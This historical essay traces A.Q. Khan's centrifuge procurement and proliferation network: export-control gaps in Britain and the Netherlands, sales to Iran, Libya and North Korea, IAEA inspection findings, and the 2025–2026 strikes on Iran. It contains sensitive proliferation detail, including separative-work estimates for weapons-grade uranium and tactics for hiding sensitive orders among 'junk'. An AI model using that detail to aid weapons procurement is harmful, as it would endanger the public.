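Centrifuge motors need alternating current at a much higher frequency than the mains supply, and inverters provide it. In 1976 the British government learned that Pakistan wanted to buy inverters from Emerson Electric Industrial Controls, the British subsidiary of an American company. The stated user was an ordnance factory in Rawalpindi. Officials had reason to suspect a centrifuge plant, but they saw no way to stop the sale under British law and did nothing.

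British diplomats explained this to the Americans in March 1978, after Emerson had received a second enquiry, and asked whether the US government thought the trigger list covered inverters. Allen Locke of the State Department replied that inverters might fall within the spirit of the list, if not the letter. He added that his government had no information that Pakistan was working on centrifuge enrichment, although Khan had been back for more than two years. *UK Inquiry on Exports of Inverters to Pakistan* (Locke, 1978) contains his memo and the British note.

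That July, Frank Allaun, a Labour MP, began asking questions in parliament about the sales. Khan blamed a German who had failed to get an order, and complained to his friend in Canada that the man had written to a Labour party member. Tony Benn, the energy secretary, told Allaun that equipment specially designed for centrifuge plants had not needed a licence at the time of the first sale but did now, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 21 July 1978 vol 954 cc454-5W* (1978). It was still unclear whether inverters needed a licence, because they also have ordinary industrial uses.

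The second contract was for 12 large inverters worth £1.25 million, and Emerson refused to give it up, according to *Page 130 from FCO 372113* (2023). A British intermediary, Weargate Engineering, was involved. On 9 November 1978 ministers began requiring licences for inverters of this type, and they refused one for the Pakistani order. Allaun said the following summer that a third of the order had already left and the rest was finished and still in the factory (Hansard's *HC Deb 11 July 1979 vol 970 c200W* (1979)). The government had assured him that a shipment in August 1978 was irrelevant to nuclear weapons. When he asked why, the new Conservative trade minister, Cecil Parkinson, said he could not account for a decision by a member of the previous administration (Hansard's *HC Deb 09 July 1979 vol 970 c39W* (1979)).

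The ban came too late to deny Pakistan the technology. The first contract had already given it similar inverters, engineers trained to maintain and repair them, and enough information to have an ordinary electronics manufacturer make more, according to *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113* (2023). The Foreign Office accepted that it might only achieve a delay. In 1980 Emerson told the government about another possible Pakistani order, which the company was willing to fill after losing money on the Weargate contract. Officials discussed amending the control list again (*Pages 8-9 from FCO 961107 Nuclear Power Matters in Pakistan 1980* (2023)), which suggests that the existing list may not have covered the new order.

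*The United Kingdom, the United States, and Nuclear Proliferation in South Asia* (Craig, 2014) argues that British governments often put economic interests ahead of non-proliferation. Officials gave a legal reason for their inaction in 1976, but the law does not fully explain the delay, because ministers could have changed the list then, as they did two years later.

### Longer lists and better-hidden orders

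Each new control left something out.

| Date | What came under control | What a buyer could still try |
|---|---|---|
| By July 1978 | Britain: equipment specially designed for gas centrifuges | General-purpose inverters |
| November 1978 | Britain: inverters of the relevant type | Their parts |
| 1979 | Britain: parts and sub-assemblies of those inverters | Suppliers in other countries |
| 1980 (planned) | Netherlands: a revised nuclear list and technical documents | Unlisted components |
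| 1996 | Netherlands: any goods that officials suspect are for weapons of mass destruction | Goods bought abroad that never enter the Netherlands |

Hansard's *HC Deb 02 July 1979 vol 969 c431W* (1979) records the 1979 step, and Slijper describes the 1996 "catch-all" clause. Before 1996, Dutch officials often had to rely on persuasion. In 1986 they told Slebos that he could export a batch of small steel balls suitable for centrifuges, because the balls were not on the list, but that the officials were equally free to discourage his suppliers.

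Britain and the United States also tried to get other countries to act. According to the National Security Archive (2011), Washington made some 300 formal diplomatic approaches over sales to Pakistan between November 1978 and August 1981. A West German diplomat was confident that his country's controls were more than adequate, but it took several approaches to stop West German inverter exports. According to Dodis' *Problemkreis Pakistan* (1979), an archive record of a confidential Swiss memo, the Swiss energy office considered American threats of economic pressure blackmail, though it also called certain Swiss exporters irresponsible.

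Richard Williamson, an official at the US arms control agency, judged in 1981 that the campaign had been "relatively successful", especially against enrichment. He was assessing his own government's work, but he gave examples. The campaign had stopped shipments of centrifuge rotors from Switzerland and of bellows, another centrifuge part, from France, although 1,000 bellows had already got through. One aim of the campaign was to force Pakistan to make more parts itself, which would be slow.

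Buyers responded by going elsewhere. The National Security Archive's *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* shows that by 1984 the Americans were arguing with Turkey about inverters. After the Dutch refused Slebos a licence for a Japanese lathe, supposedly for the Punjab Fertilizer Company, his lawyer told the court that the company had since bought two identical lathes directly from Japan. Slebos carried on after an official warning in 1980. He later said he was short of money and thought he was risking only a fine.

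KRL also hid sensitive items in large orders of "junk". *KRL Junk Orders* (Lewis, 2005) summarises the journalist Mark Hibbs's reporting on this practice, which drew on officials and intelligence documents. Sometimes KRL first ordered a few of the parts it needed mixed with similar parts it did not need. Once these had passed customs and the buyer had a record of harmless trade, KRL ordered only the parts it wanted. When it ordered tubes this way, Hibbs's sources could find no use in Pakistan's programme for the extra sizes. Slebos's later shipments of lubricants, filters, switches and tools, which a Dutch investigator compared to outfitting a hardware store, are harder to interpret. Some may have been camouflage, but a large laboratory also needs ordinary supplies.

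### What Kahuta produced

Khan said he had working prototypes within two years. On 4 June 1978 he wrote to his friend in Canada that his team had put "air" in the machine and got "the right product" for the first time. The Nation takes "air" to mean helium used in place of uranium gas. But Khan added that the efficiency matched theory, which sounds more like a first successful separation of uranium.

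Keeping whole cascades running was harder. Khan's team had put speed ahead of precision, and a Western intelligence official cited by Clary said that breakdowns had devastated the first cascades within five years. In early summer 1981, State Department intelligence estimated that Pakistan could probably build a workable device, but that Kahuta was unlikely to produce enough material for a test until 1983 (Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*). By the mid-1980s the plant had made enough HEU for a weapon, and China had helped with the design.

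Pakistan took roughly nine years, as Union Carbide's analysts had estimated in 1964, though its outside know-how was European, not American. The match may be luck, since the estimate was rough, but it gives little reason to think that export controls delayed Pakistan by many years.

### From importing to exporting

During the 1980s KRL replaced the P-1 with the faster P-2, which left Khan with P-1 machines and parts that Pakistan no longer needed. Carnegie Endowment (2005) reports that in the mid-1980s he also began ordering twice as many components as the Pakistani programme required. Clary dates the over-ordering to the late 1980s and is less definite about it. Doubled orders would suggest that Khan already meant to sell, while the upgrade alone could explain the surplus P-1s.

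Pakistan still needed spares and new parts, but the rush to equip Kahuta was over, and Khan's exports offered the foreign traders new work. Albright and Hinderstein name this extra business as one motive for the sales, alongside profit for Khan. Slebos denied taking part and said his job ended with Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998.

Khan could use the same contacts, front companies and shipping routes for exports. Clary (2005) argues in his thesis, *The A. Q. Khan network causes and implications*, that the export business grew out of part of the state's procurement network. Pakistan had wanted a bomb quickly and in secret, so it gave Khan wide autonomy and almost no oversight. He could send aircraft to collect parts and get containers through customs. Four agencies screened most people who entered the nuclear establishment, but only their own organisations screened top officials, so Khan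 in effect vouched for himself and his closest deputies. The officers in charge of security at KRL were close to retirement, and Clary thinks some were lenient with Khan, hoping he would give them jobs.

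## Iran, the first customer, and the offers others refused

By the mid-1980s Khan had surplus P-1 parts, and Iran was looking for a supplier. After the 1979 revolution, Iran's nuclear contracts with Western firms, worth about $10 billion, were not fulfilled, and its later attempts to buy research reactors from Argentina, China, India and the Soviet Union failed. In interviews for the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007), Iranian officials said these failures led them to decide to buy enrichment technology on the black market.

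Iran concealed the purchases until October 2003, so much of the story depends on what it told inspectors afterwards. The IAEA checked Iran's account against interviews with network members, shipping papers and its own inquiries into purchases. Iran had to correct several of the dates it had given.

### The 1987 offer

On 28 February 1987 the president of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI) wrote to the prime minister about acquiring centrifuges, adding that the work "should be treated fully confidentially". The prime minister endorsed the letter five days later.

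Iran says the only surviving record of the offer itself is one handwritten page, which it showed to inspectors in January 2005. Goldschmidt (2005), the IAEA's head of safeguards, described the page to the agency's board in *Statement by Deputy Director General Goldschmidt (GOV/OR.1119) (Excerpts)*. The seller offered a disassembled sample centrifuge with drawings and specifications, plans for a "complete plant", and materials for 2,000 centrifuges. The page also mentioned vacuum and electrical equipment and the means to convert uranium to metal and cast it.

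Iran says the network delivered only some components of two disassembled centrifuges and the supporting drawings. It says it bought some of the other equipment directly from other suppliers, and that it did not request or receive the casting equipment, although a document on casting uranium came with the papers.

The documents were probably more valuable than the parts. They included detailed drawings of P-1 components, assembly instructions, and a layout for six cascades of 168 machines each. The IAEA noted in its November 2005 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, that many of the documents dated from between the late 1970s and the mid-1980s. Pakistan was building and running Kahuta during those years.

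The IAEA's accounts of the deal give no price. The New World's *The father of Iran's nuclear programme*, an article co-written by a former chair of the US National Intelligence Council, puts it at $3 million. But it also dates Khan's final departure from the Netherlands to June 1975, six months too early, so its figure warrants some caution.

The handwritten page has no names or signatures, and in November 2007 the IAEA still did not know who wrote it. Arms Control Wonk's *1987 Meeting Between Iran and AQ Khan Network* (2005) took Goldschmidt's statement as confirmation of a Washington Post report that the Khan network had made the offer. The IAEA later interviewed members of the network and concluded that Iran's account of its 1987 purchase was consistent with the other evidence.

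### The second deal

Iran says it had no contact with the network from 1987 until 1993. That year, by its account, someone from the network approached an employee of a company that bought computers for the state planning organisation. This person orally offered P-1 documents and components for 500 centrifuges. The head of the planning organisation realised he had no authority to buy such things and reported the offer to his superiors, and the AEOI took over the negotiations.

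The IAEA could not confirm that the network had approached Iran first, and Iran's changing dates gave it reason to be careful. Iran had said that its representatives first met the sellers in October 1994, but its own shipping papers showed parts arriving in January 1994. Iran then checked a passport and reported two earlier trips, in August and December 1993. Inspectors saw stamps in the passport that seemed to support this, according to the September edition of the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005). Iran also changed the delivery date it had given for some new bellows from 1997 to 1995, as the IAEA's *Statement of the DDG-SG on 16 June 2005* (2005) records. The earlier dates could have been honest mistakes about events a decade old. But Iran corrected them only after inspectors had asked for documents, and the shipping papers did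 not show in any detail what was in the containers.

After interviewing Libyan officials and members of the network, the IAEA concluded that Libya had originally ordered most of the items that reached Iran between 1994 and 1996. It is not clear why the network diverted them. The network also gave Iran P-1 design documents similar to those it had delivered in 1987. Inspectors wanted to know why Iran needed a second set, since another group in the country might also have been working on centrifuges, but they found no such group.

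Iran was unhappy with the goods. It told the IAEA that its officials met the sellers up to ten times between 1996 and 1999 to complain about poor components and ask technical questions. At a meeting in Dubai in 1996, the network gave Iran a full set of general P-2 drawings as compensation. In November 2005 Iran still maintained that it had never discussed the P-2 in these years, but its later account of the handover is more credible because key members of the network confirmed it.

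### Uranium on second-hand parts

Some of the best evidence about the parts came from microscopic particles of uranium. A centrifuge that has held enriched uranium keeps particles of it on its surfaces, even after someone has taken the centrifuge apart and sold it. Inspectors wipe equipment and walls with cloths, and a laboratory measures the enrichment of the particles they collect.

In Iran, inspectors found particles of low-enriched uranium and HEU that did not match anything Iran had declared. Iran said it had never used centrifuges to enrich uranium beyond 1.2% and that the particles must have come from imported components. This was plausible because Kahuta had been making HEU since the 1980s, but a country that had secretly made HEU would have offered the same explanation.

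Inspectors therefore looked for traces of the parts' earlier history. They first took samples at a site in another country where Iran said the network had stored the components before shipping them. They found no nuclear material, but this settled little, because parts packed in crates might have left no traces and the inspectors took the samples about ten years later.

The better test was to compare the particles with those on components that had never been to Iran. In May 2005 the IAEA received centrifuge components from a member state it did not name, almost certainly Pakistan, where the P-1 came from. The IAEA's laboratory finished analysing swipes from the components in early August, and the agency concluded that the results "tend, on balance, to support" a foreign origin for most of the HEU particles.

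This removed the most alarming evidence against Iran but strengthened the case that its parts came from Pakistan's programme. The sources of the low-enriched particles and some of the HEU remained uncertain. In November 2007, the IAEA was still asking about contaminated equipment at an Iranian technical university.

### Nineteen years from drawings to a cascade

The dates and machine counts below come from the IAEA's reports, except for the 2006 cascade, which Wood and colleagues describe.

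| Date | Stage | Centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | First drawings and sample parts | Parts of two |
| 1994–1996 | Second delivery | Parts for 500 |
| 1999 and 2002 | Tests with uranium gas at the Kalaye Electric workshop | Test machines only |
| April 2006 | First complete cascade under test at Natanz | 164 |
| November 2007 | Main plant at Natanz, with uranium in every cascade | 2,952, in 18 cascades |

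Pakistan had enough HEU for a weapon about nine years after Khan returned, while Iran took nineteen years to get from its first centrifuge drawings to a single working cascade, which produced minute quantities of low-enriched uranium.

One reason is that Iran hardly tried at first. It told the IAEA that only three researchers worked on the P-1 between 1987 and 1993, and that the project remained small until 1997. Iran also said it had trouble making components and getting machines to run reliably, and the technical questions its staff sent to the network support this. The 500 sets of parts did not solve these problems because many of them were poorly made.

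Iran says it tested P-1s successfully at the end of the 1990s and then decided to build an enrichment plant. It considered three locations and chose Natanz. It bought vacuum equipment, special steel and high-strength aluminium abroad. Domestic workshops, most of them owned by military industrial organisations, made the components.

Diplomacy explains some of the remaining delay. Outsiders revealed the programme in August 2002, and Iran suspended enrichment from November 2003 until January 2006. Without the suspension, Iran might have had its first cascade roughly two years earlier, still seventeen years after it received the drawings.

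After 2006 Iran added machines quickly, but they did not work especially well. By November 2007 it had fed about 1,240 kg of uranium hexafluoride into the main plant over some nine months, less than inspectors expected for a plant of that design. The highest enrichment the IAEA measured there was 4.0%. With tails at 0.3%, enriching all that gas to 4% would take roughly 500 SWU. At 2 SWU a year each, 2,952 machines could do about 5,900 SWU in a year. Iran was still installing cascades during those nine months, so the comparison is a little unfair, but the gap is large.

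### From the P-2 to Iran's own designs

Iran says it did no work on the P-2 drawings from 1996 until 2002 because it did not yet have the skills to make the machine. The AEOI then hired a private company to build a modified version. The company's owner found most of his materials in Iran but had to import magnets. He acquired 150 and tried to buy tens of thousands more, but the suppliers cancelled those orders. The size of the orders suggests that someone was considering a large plant.

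The IAEA was at first sceptical about the six-year gap. The contractor had adapted the design for composite rotors soon after he had supposedly first seen the drawings, and inspectors wondered whether someone had done the work earlier. By 2007 they had examined his workshop, contract and logbooks and found no credible evidence that Iran had acquired P-2 machines or components in the 1990s. They accepted that his declared work was consistent with their findings.

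In November 2007 Iran told the IAEA that it was testing a new generation of centrifuges mechanically, without uranium. It later installed more powerful models alongside the IR-1, including the IR-2m, a descendant of the P-2. The P-2 drawings thus eventually helped Iran's enrichment, though they had contributed nothing to it for more than a decade.

### The strikes of 2025 and 2026

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% when Israel attacked on 13 June 2025. Uranium at 60% needs little further enrichment to reach 90%. By the separative-work formula, making 25 kg of 90% uranium from it takes about 56 separative work units (SWU) with tails at 20%, compared with about 4,800 SWU from natural uranium. This would use about 44 kg of the stock, so Iran had enough for ten weapons at 25 kg each.

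Israel's attacks lasted until 24 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The two countries attacked again from 28 February 2026. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the first campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants, except for a new one at Isfahan whose condition is unknown. The 2025 strikes also hit two centrifuge manufacturing sites, at Karaj and Kalaye Electric, and the 2026 strikes hit Karaj again, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026).

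Much of the 60% uranium probably survived. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites the same institute's estimate that 265 to 287 kg may lie buried at Isfahan and up to 80 kg at Fordow, with the rest believed to be at Natanz. The article also puts the whole 440 kg at Isfahan, but the IAEA's figure is for the entire country. Most of the uranium is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, so Iran could move it without heavy transport if it could get into the tunnels. American intelligence agencies reportedly believe that Iranians can still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening.

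Satellite pictures had shown regular vehicle traffic near the tunnel entrance there before the second campaign, the IAEA reported in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). Inspectors could not go there to check what the vehicles were doing.

Nobody outside Iran knows with confidence how many centrifuges are left. In February 2021, more than four years before the first strikes, the IAEA lost access to the workshops that make and assemble them, so it had no complete count even before the strikes. Israeli intelligence believes that Iran has moved thousands of machines underground, according to *Israel warns Iran moved thousands of nuclear centrifuges deep underground* (Swan, 2026). *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, names a tunnel complex at Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz, as a possible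 place to rebuild the programme. Neither claim establishes that Iran is running a plant there.

The new plant at Isfahan is another gap in what inspectors know. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. On 13 November 2026 Reuters reported, from a confidential IAEA document, that the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Iran had not let inspectors back into any of the bombed facilities. The IAEA's board had already reported Iran to the UN Security Council, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*.

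### Bombing and knowledge

Analysts disagree about the strikes, but most think Iran could rebuild its nuclear programme. Ephraim Asculai, interviewed in Cohen's *The threat from Isfahan* (2026), thinks the attacks significantly delayed the programme but left Iran with the resources to start again. Former security officials quoted in Ynet's *There's no single component that, if destroyed, would make Iran's nuclear program* (2026) count expertise, enriched uranium and advanced centrifuges among those resources.

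Agahi (2026), in *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?*, argues that bombing cannot remove what scientists have learned and passed on. Israel also tried to kill the people with this knowledge, and at least 14 nuclear scientists reportedly died in the 2025 attacks. Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, argued that losing senior scientists would significantly damage Iran's ability to rebuild. Agahi accepts that their loss may slow the work temporarily, but points out that others can continue it.

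Her main example is the assassination of the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020. Iran's parliament responded with a law requiring enrichment to 20% and more use of advanced centrifuges if sanctions relief did not come. This shows that killing a scientist can provoke a government into expanding its programme. It is weaker evidence that a scientist's expertise survives his death, because a parliament can order more centrifuges either way.

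Iran had P-1 drawings for about twelve years before it could run the machines successfully, so practical skill was scarce and slow to build. In the 1990s, losing a few people might have set the programme back by years. By 2025 Iran had been making centrifuges at home for more than two decades, and many more people knew how. Agahi is therefore probably right that the knowledge survives, but Zarka's point still partly holds, because new staff would need time to learn and Iran would have to replace its workshops.

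### Iraq's refusal

Khan also offered Iraq centrifuge technology in 1990. Wood and colleagues say that Iraq declined because it feared a sting operation. The fear was reasonable, because Iraq had a secret nuclear programme and a stranger was offering the technology it wanted.

Iraq also had less need to take a risk on the offer, because the experts from MAN Technologie were already helping it. It had started a centrifuge programme in the summer of 1987, and it built and tested a modified version of an old URENCO machine shortly before the Gulf War began in January 1991. Iran had no comparable source when it accepted the network's offer in 1987. Iraq may therefore have refused as much because it had another supplier as because it was suspicious of the network.

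### Was there a fourth customer?

The confirmed customers are Iran, North Korea and Libya. In February 2004 George Tenet, the director of the CIA, spoke of the network offering its wares to "countries like North Korea and Iran", wording that could include others. Later that month President George W. Bush named only the three confirmed customers. *Pakistan Aided Iran With Centrifuge Technology* (Kerr, 2004) quotes both statements. Tenet's phrase is too vague to count as evidence of another sale, particularly as he was talking about offers.

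Khan looked for more buyers. The New World reports that he tried and failed to sell to Syria as well as Iraq, though it gives no details of the approach to Syria. If Iran's account of 1993 is true, the network also approached potential customers unprompted. Given these efforts, Khan could well have found a fourth buyer.

Missing goods are poor evidence of another customer, as the second Iranian deal shows. Anyone checking Libya's early orders against its deliveries would have found a large gap, but the missing parts had gone to Iran, which was already a customer of the network.

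In 2008, more than four years after the network collapsed, Wood and colleagues still traced the spread of Pakistan's centrifuges only to the three known buyers. A fourth country trying to build a plant would probably have needed years of testing and many purchases abroad, as Iran did, and someone might have noticed any of those purchases. A sale of drawings alone would be much harder to rule out. Iran says it kept its P-2 drawings for six years without working on them, and a buyer who never started work would leave very little for inspectors to find.

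## North Korea and the role of the Pakistani state

North Korea is the least documented of the network's three confirmed customers. Iran and Libya eventually showed inspectors their centrifuges and explained how they got them, while North Korea denied buying any. But North Korea is also the most useful case for judging whether Khan acted alone, because it sold Pakistan ballistic missiles in an official deal handled by Khan's laboratory.

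### Missiles for Pakistan

By the early 1990s Pakistan could make HEU and wanted missiles that could carry a warhead to most of India. KRL ran one of the country's two missile programmes and based its missile on North Korea's No Dong. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2006), Pakistani officials saw a prototype in 1992 and a test flight in 1993, and Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto reportedly visited Pyongyang that December. She denied that missiles were on the agenda. Many observers believe Pakistan received 12 to 25 complete missiles in the late 1990s. KRL's version, the Ghauri, has a range of 1,500 km and first flew in April 1998.

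North Korea had reason to want centrifuges because it had frozen its plutonium production under the Agreed Framework, a 1994 deal with the United States. Enriched uranium offered another route to a bomb, in plants that would be hard to detect by satellite. North Korea's interest was probably older than the deal, since it reportedly bought a furnace with possible centrifuge uses from the German firm Leybold in 1987.

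The missile contract brought North Korean engineers to Kahuta for several years from about 1993. In *A.Q. Khan's Thirteen-Page Confession*, a statement he wrote for Pakistani investigators in 2004, Khan says they worked mostly in two machine shops that also made and assembled centrifuges. They became interested in what they saw.

### What North Korea received

Khan's statement also describes the goods most exactly. He says his staff prepared 20 outdated P-1s, and that the North Koreans then also asked for four P-2s. Pervez Musharraf, who became army chief in October 1998 and seized power a year later, gives a similar list in *In the Line of Fire* (2006): "nearly two dozen" centrifuges of both types, some special oils, a flow meter and coaching.

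Khan and Musharraf's agreement on the number of centrifuges is weaker evidence than it looks, because Musharraf's government had interrogated Khan and may have taken the number from him. In September 2005, after two years of questioning, Musharraf still said "probably a dozen" (SpaceWar's *Musharraf Khan Supplied Probably A Dozen Centrifuges To Pyongyang* (2005)).

In February 2004, CIA director George Tenet told the Senate that North Korea was pursuing large-scale enrichment with Khan's technology. The next month, the New York Times described a classified report on Khan's trade with North Korea. One senior official summed up the trade as "the complete package", including uranium gas. Arms Control Wonk's *Musharraf On Khan & North Korea* quotes the article alongside an interview in which Musharraf said he was unsure about the gas.

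| Item | Khan | Musharraf | American officials | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample centrifuges | 20 P-1s and four P-2s | "Nearly two dozen" | Centrifuges from KRL | Very likely, number uncertain |
| Drawings | "Some drawings", in a 2003 letter | Not listed | Designs for older and newer machines | Likely |
| Training | A colleague may have explained "some details" | Coaching and visits to secret plants | Not specified | Very likely |
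| Uranium gas | A few kilograms, depleted | Possible, but too little to matter | Supplied by KRL | A sample is likely, a large supply unproven |
| Shopping list of parts and suppliers | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Parts from some of Libya's suppliers | Plausible, on indirect evidence |

North Korean Vice Minister Kim Gye Gwan told American visitors in January 2004 that his country had no highly enriched uranium programme and had never admitted to one. North Korea maintained this denial until September 2009, when it told the UN Security Council that its enrichment experiments had succeeded.

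### What Hecker saw at Yongbyon

On 12 November 2010 North Korea showed a centrifuge plant to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and two Stanford colleagues. Hecker (2010) writes in *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* that he had expected a few small cascades, but from an observation deck he saw two long halls of centrifuges and a control room that would have fitted into a modern American plant. The chief process engineer said the plant had 2,000 machines in six cascades, was making reactor fuel, and had a capacity of 8,000 SWU a year.

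Hecker could not check whether the plant was running. He calculated that if it worked as described, the operators could rearrange the cascades to make up to 40 kg of highly enriched uranium a year.

The engineer said the machines were not P-1s and that their rotors, the spinning cylinders, contained iron. The P-1 has aluminium rotors, so Hecker concluded that these were most likely P-2s. The stated capacity matches the P-2 a little less well, since 4 SWU per machine is above the P-1's usual rating of 2–3 but below the P-2's 5–6. A new plant might well run below its rating, and the figure was only what the engineer chose to tell his visitors.

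He also said that North Korea had made every component itself, modelling them on the centrifuges at Almelo and at a Japanese plant. The P-2 descends from a URENCO design, but Khan's four samples are a much more direct explanation than Almelo, though they would not explain where the other 1,996 machines came from. Hecker cites research by David Albright and Paul Brannan that found that North Koreans had been trained at KRL and that there was a pattern of purchases through commercial firms in China. He still called the question of how North Korea had got so far one of the most puzzling, and he wanted analysts to look again at possible exchanges with Iran.

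North Korea said it had started building the plant in April 2009. Hecker had been inside the same building in February 2008, when it was a workshop for reactor fuel, so the centrifuges were certainly new there. North Korea is very unlikely to have installed 2,000 machines in 19 months without practising somewhere else first. The CIA had told Congress in 2002 that North Korea was building a plant that might be producing weapons material by the middle of the decade. The Yongbyon halls cannot have been that plant, so either North Korea had another one or the CIA was wrong about the timing.

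### New plants in 2026

North Korea has since expanded its uranium enrichment capacity considerably. The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026) reports that in September the IAEA found a second enrichment building at Yongbyon, with room for up to 28 cascades. An enlarged annex at Kangson, another enrichment site, had also started operating. In November, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said that North Korea was extending the original Yongbyon plant too. Construction began in mid-September and the exterior was complete by late October, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026).

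If the new cascades are the same size and quality as those Hecker was told about, 28 of them would hold about 9,300 machines and produce about 37,000 SWU a year, enough for seven or eight bombs made from natural uranium at 4,800 SWU each. This estimate is rough at best, because North Korea may have changed both the machines and the size of the cascades. The IAEA has had no inspectors in the country since 2009 and relies on satellite images and open sources, including photographs from North Korean state media.

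### The case that Khan acted alone

Pakistan officially maintains that Khan sold the technology for money and that no government or army chief knew. Musharraf calls it "completely and entirely" Khan's show, but admits that nobody audited the money the state gave Khan.

Clary's thesis concludes that Khan was "largely a rogue actor". Its central argument, as quoted in Dawn, is that for the Pakistani state the dangers were "too great, the benefits too small". The visible gains went to Khan and his partners, who had bank accounts in Pakistan, Dubai and Switzerland. *The Secret Treachery of A.Q. Khan* (Pollack 2012) reports that Pakistani investigators traced $8 million to Khan's accounts soon after Musharraf took power.

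Pollack suggests that India was the "fourth customer" that members of the network spoke of. Indian tender documents describe a centrifuge much like the P-2, and a German engineer who supplied the Khan network also sold equipment to India. The evidence is circumstantial, and Khan's partners could have sold the design without telling him. But if Pollack is right, the network was selling to Pakistan's main enemy, which no Pakistani government would have approved.

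Musharraf's own memoir is the main difficulty for the official account. He writes that in early 1999 he received a report that North Korean nuclear experts, disguised as missile engineers, were getting secret briefings on centrifuges at KRL. Musharraf questioned Khan, who denied it, and then left him in charge of the laboratory until March 2001. The report gave Musharraf grounds for suspicion rather than knowledge, but it was specific and turned out to be accurate.

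### The generals and the North Korean money

In December 2003, expecting arrest, Khan wrote to his wife that General Jehangir Karamat, army chief from 1996 to 1998, "took $3 million through me from the N. Koreans" and asked him to hand over drawings and machines (Khan, in *A Letter Written by A.Q. Khan to His Wife*). Khan gave a longer account in his 2004 statement. He said that army headquarters was late in paying for the missiles and that Karamat wanted $500,000 for secret army funds before releasing the money. Karamat later wanted more, and the North Koreans offered $2.5 million in return for help with enrichment. Khan says Karamat agreed, approved the P-2s separately and took the cash from him in person.

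In July 2011 the Washington Post published a letter that Khan had passed to the British journalist Simon Henderson. It is dated 15 July 1998 and apparently signed by Jon Byong Ho, a senior North Korean official in charge of arms deals. According to the letter, as quoted by Rediff (2011), Karamat had already received $3 million, and General Zulfiqar Khan half a million dollars and three sets of diamonds and rubies. The writer asks Khan to give "the agreed documents, components, etc." to an embassy official, who would fly them to North Korea on the plane that had delivered missile parts.

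Both generals denied it, and Pakistani officials called the letter a fake. Western officials told the Post that it looked authentic. An unnamed specialist in Arms Control Wonk's *Memo from Jon Byong Ho* (2011) agrees, partly because Khan was unlikely to have invented some of the contents. The letter shows him running the trade himself, at a time when he was blaming foreign suppliers. It also accuses the ISI, Pakistan's military intelligence service, of obstructing the trade and of killing the North Korean representative's wife in an attempt to kill him.

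This is a fair argument about the letter, but everything else on the generals comes from Khan, and he is a poor witness. On television in 2004, he took all the blame. In 2008, in an interview carried by Fox News (2015), he told the Associated Press that the army had supervised a shipment of P-1s to North Korea in 2000 and that Musharraf must have consented to it. In his written statement, however, he placed the centrifuge deal under Karamat, who had left office by 2000. The two accounts may describe different shipments, but Khan also had a motive to blame Musharraf, who had put him under house arrest.

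Khan also repeats implausible stories. He wrote that North Korea had received 200 kg of plutonium from the Russians in the mid-1950s. According to Arms Control Wonk's *AQ Khan Documents* (2011), that would have been about two-thirds of what the Soviet Union separated in 1955.

### Flights, payments and weak oversight

A third view is that the state ran the missile trade but hardly supervised Khan, and that some officers tolerated his other shipments. This view fits the evidence on the flights better than the other two. Government C-130 transport aircraft apparently carried missile parts from North Korea, and Khan says the centrifuges left on a North Korean plane that had brought more missile parts. The official flights do not prove that whoever authorised them knew about the centrifuges, because a couple of dozen machines could have been shipped as missile cargo.

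Khan argued in 2008 that nothing could leave without clearance from the ISI and the Strategic Plans Division, the army's nuclear security office. Musharraf set up that office only in early 1999, and informally at first. Khan's argument might apply to a shipment in 2000, but not to one under Karamat, when Khan himself was largely responsible for security at KRL. Musharraf says his men searched a chartered plane bound for North Korea after a tip about "irregular" cargo but found nothing, and that he later heard someone had warned Khan's people. If his account is true, the leadership was trying to stop Khan while somebody with access to its plans was helping him.

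How Pakistan paid for the missiles is less clear. Musharraf insists that it paid "hard cash", but in 1996 its foreign reserves fell to $773 million, about three weeks of imports, so swapping centrifuges for missiles would have been attractive. If there was a swap, the army leadership almost certainly knew, because the army owed the money for the missiles. The specialist at Arms Control Wonk reads the 1998 letter as evidence of a swap. Khan's statement, however, supports Musharraf on this point, since its account of the bribes begins with money that the army owed. Proof of payment would help greatly to settle the question.

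Cash and jewels for two generals would suggest private corruption, because a government selling technology would normally be paid through official channels. Khan's mention of secret army funds slightly weakens that inference. No published bank record traces the money to Karamat.

The US government's readiness to accept the official account is also weak evidence for it, because proof of a swap could have triggered sanctions on a government whose help the United States wanted against al-Qaeda.

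### Iran, Libya and North Korea

The Pakistani state's role probably differed by customer. Khan blames the transfer to Iran on General Aslam Beg, army chief after 1988, and General Imtiaz Ali, Bhutto's defence adviser. Fox News' *The A.Q. Khan Report by Pakistan ISI* reproduces a Pakistani document that contradicts the official line by saying Imtiaz approved the transfer. But the people the ISI had questioned were Khan and his colleagues, and Imtiaz had died in 2003. Musharraf says his agents intercepted a letter in which Khan advised Iranian friends to name dead people, as he was doing himself.

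Beg and Bhutto cannot have authorised the first sale to Iran, which took place in 1987, when Zia was still president and neither of them was in office. They may have encouraged later help, and Beg reportedly hoped for Iranian money for the defence budget.

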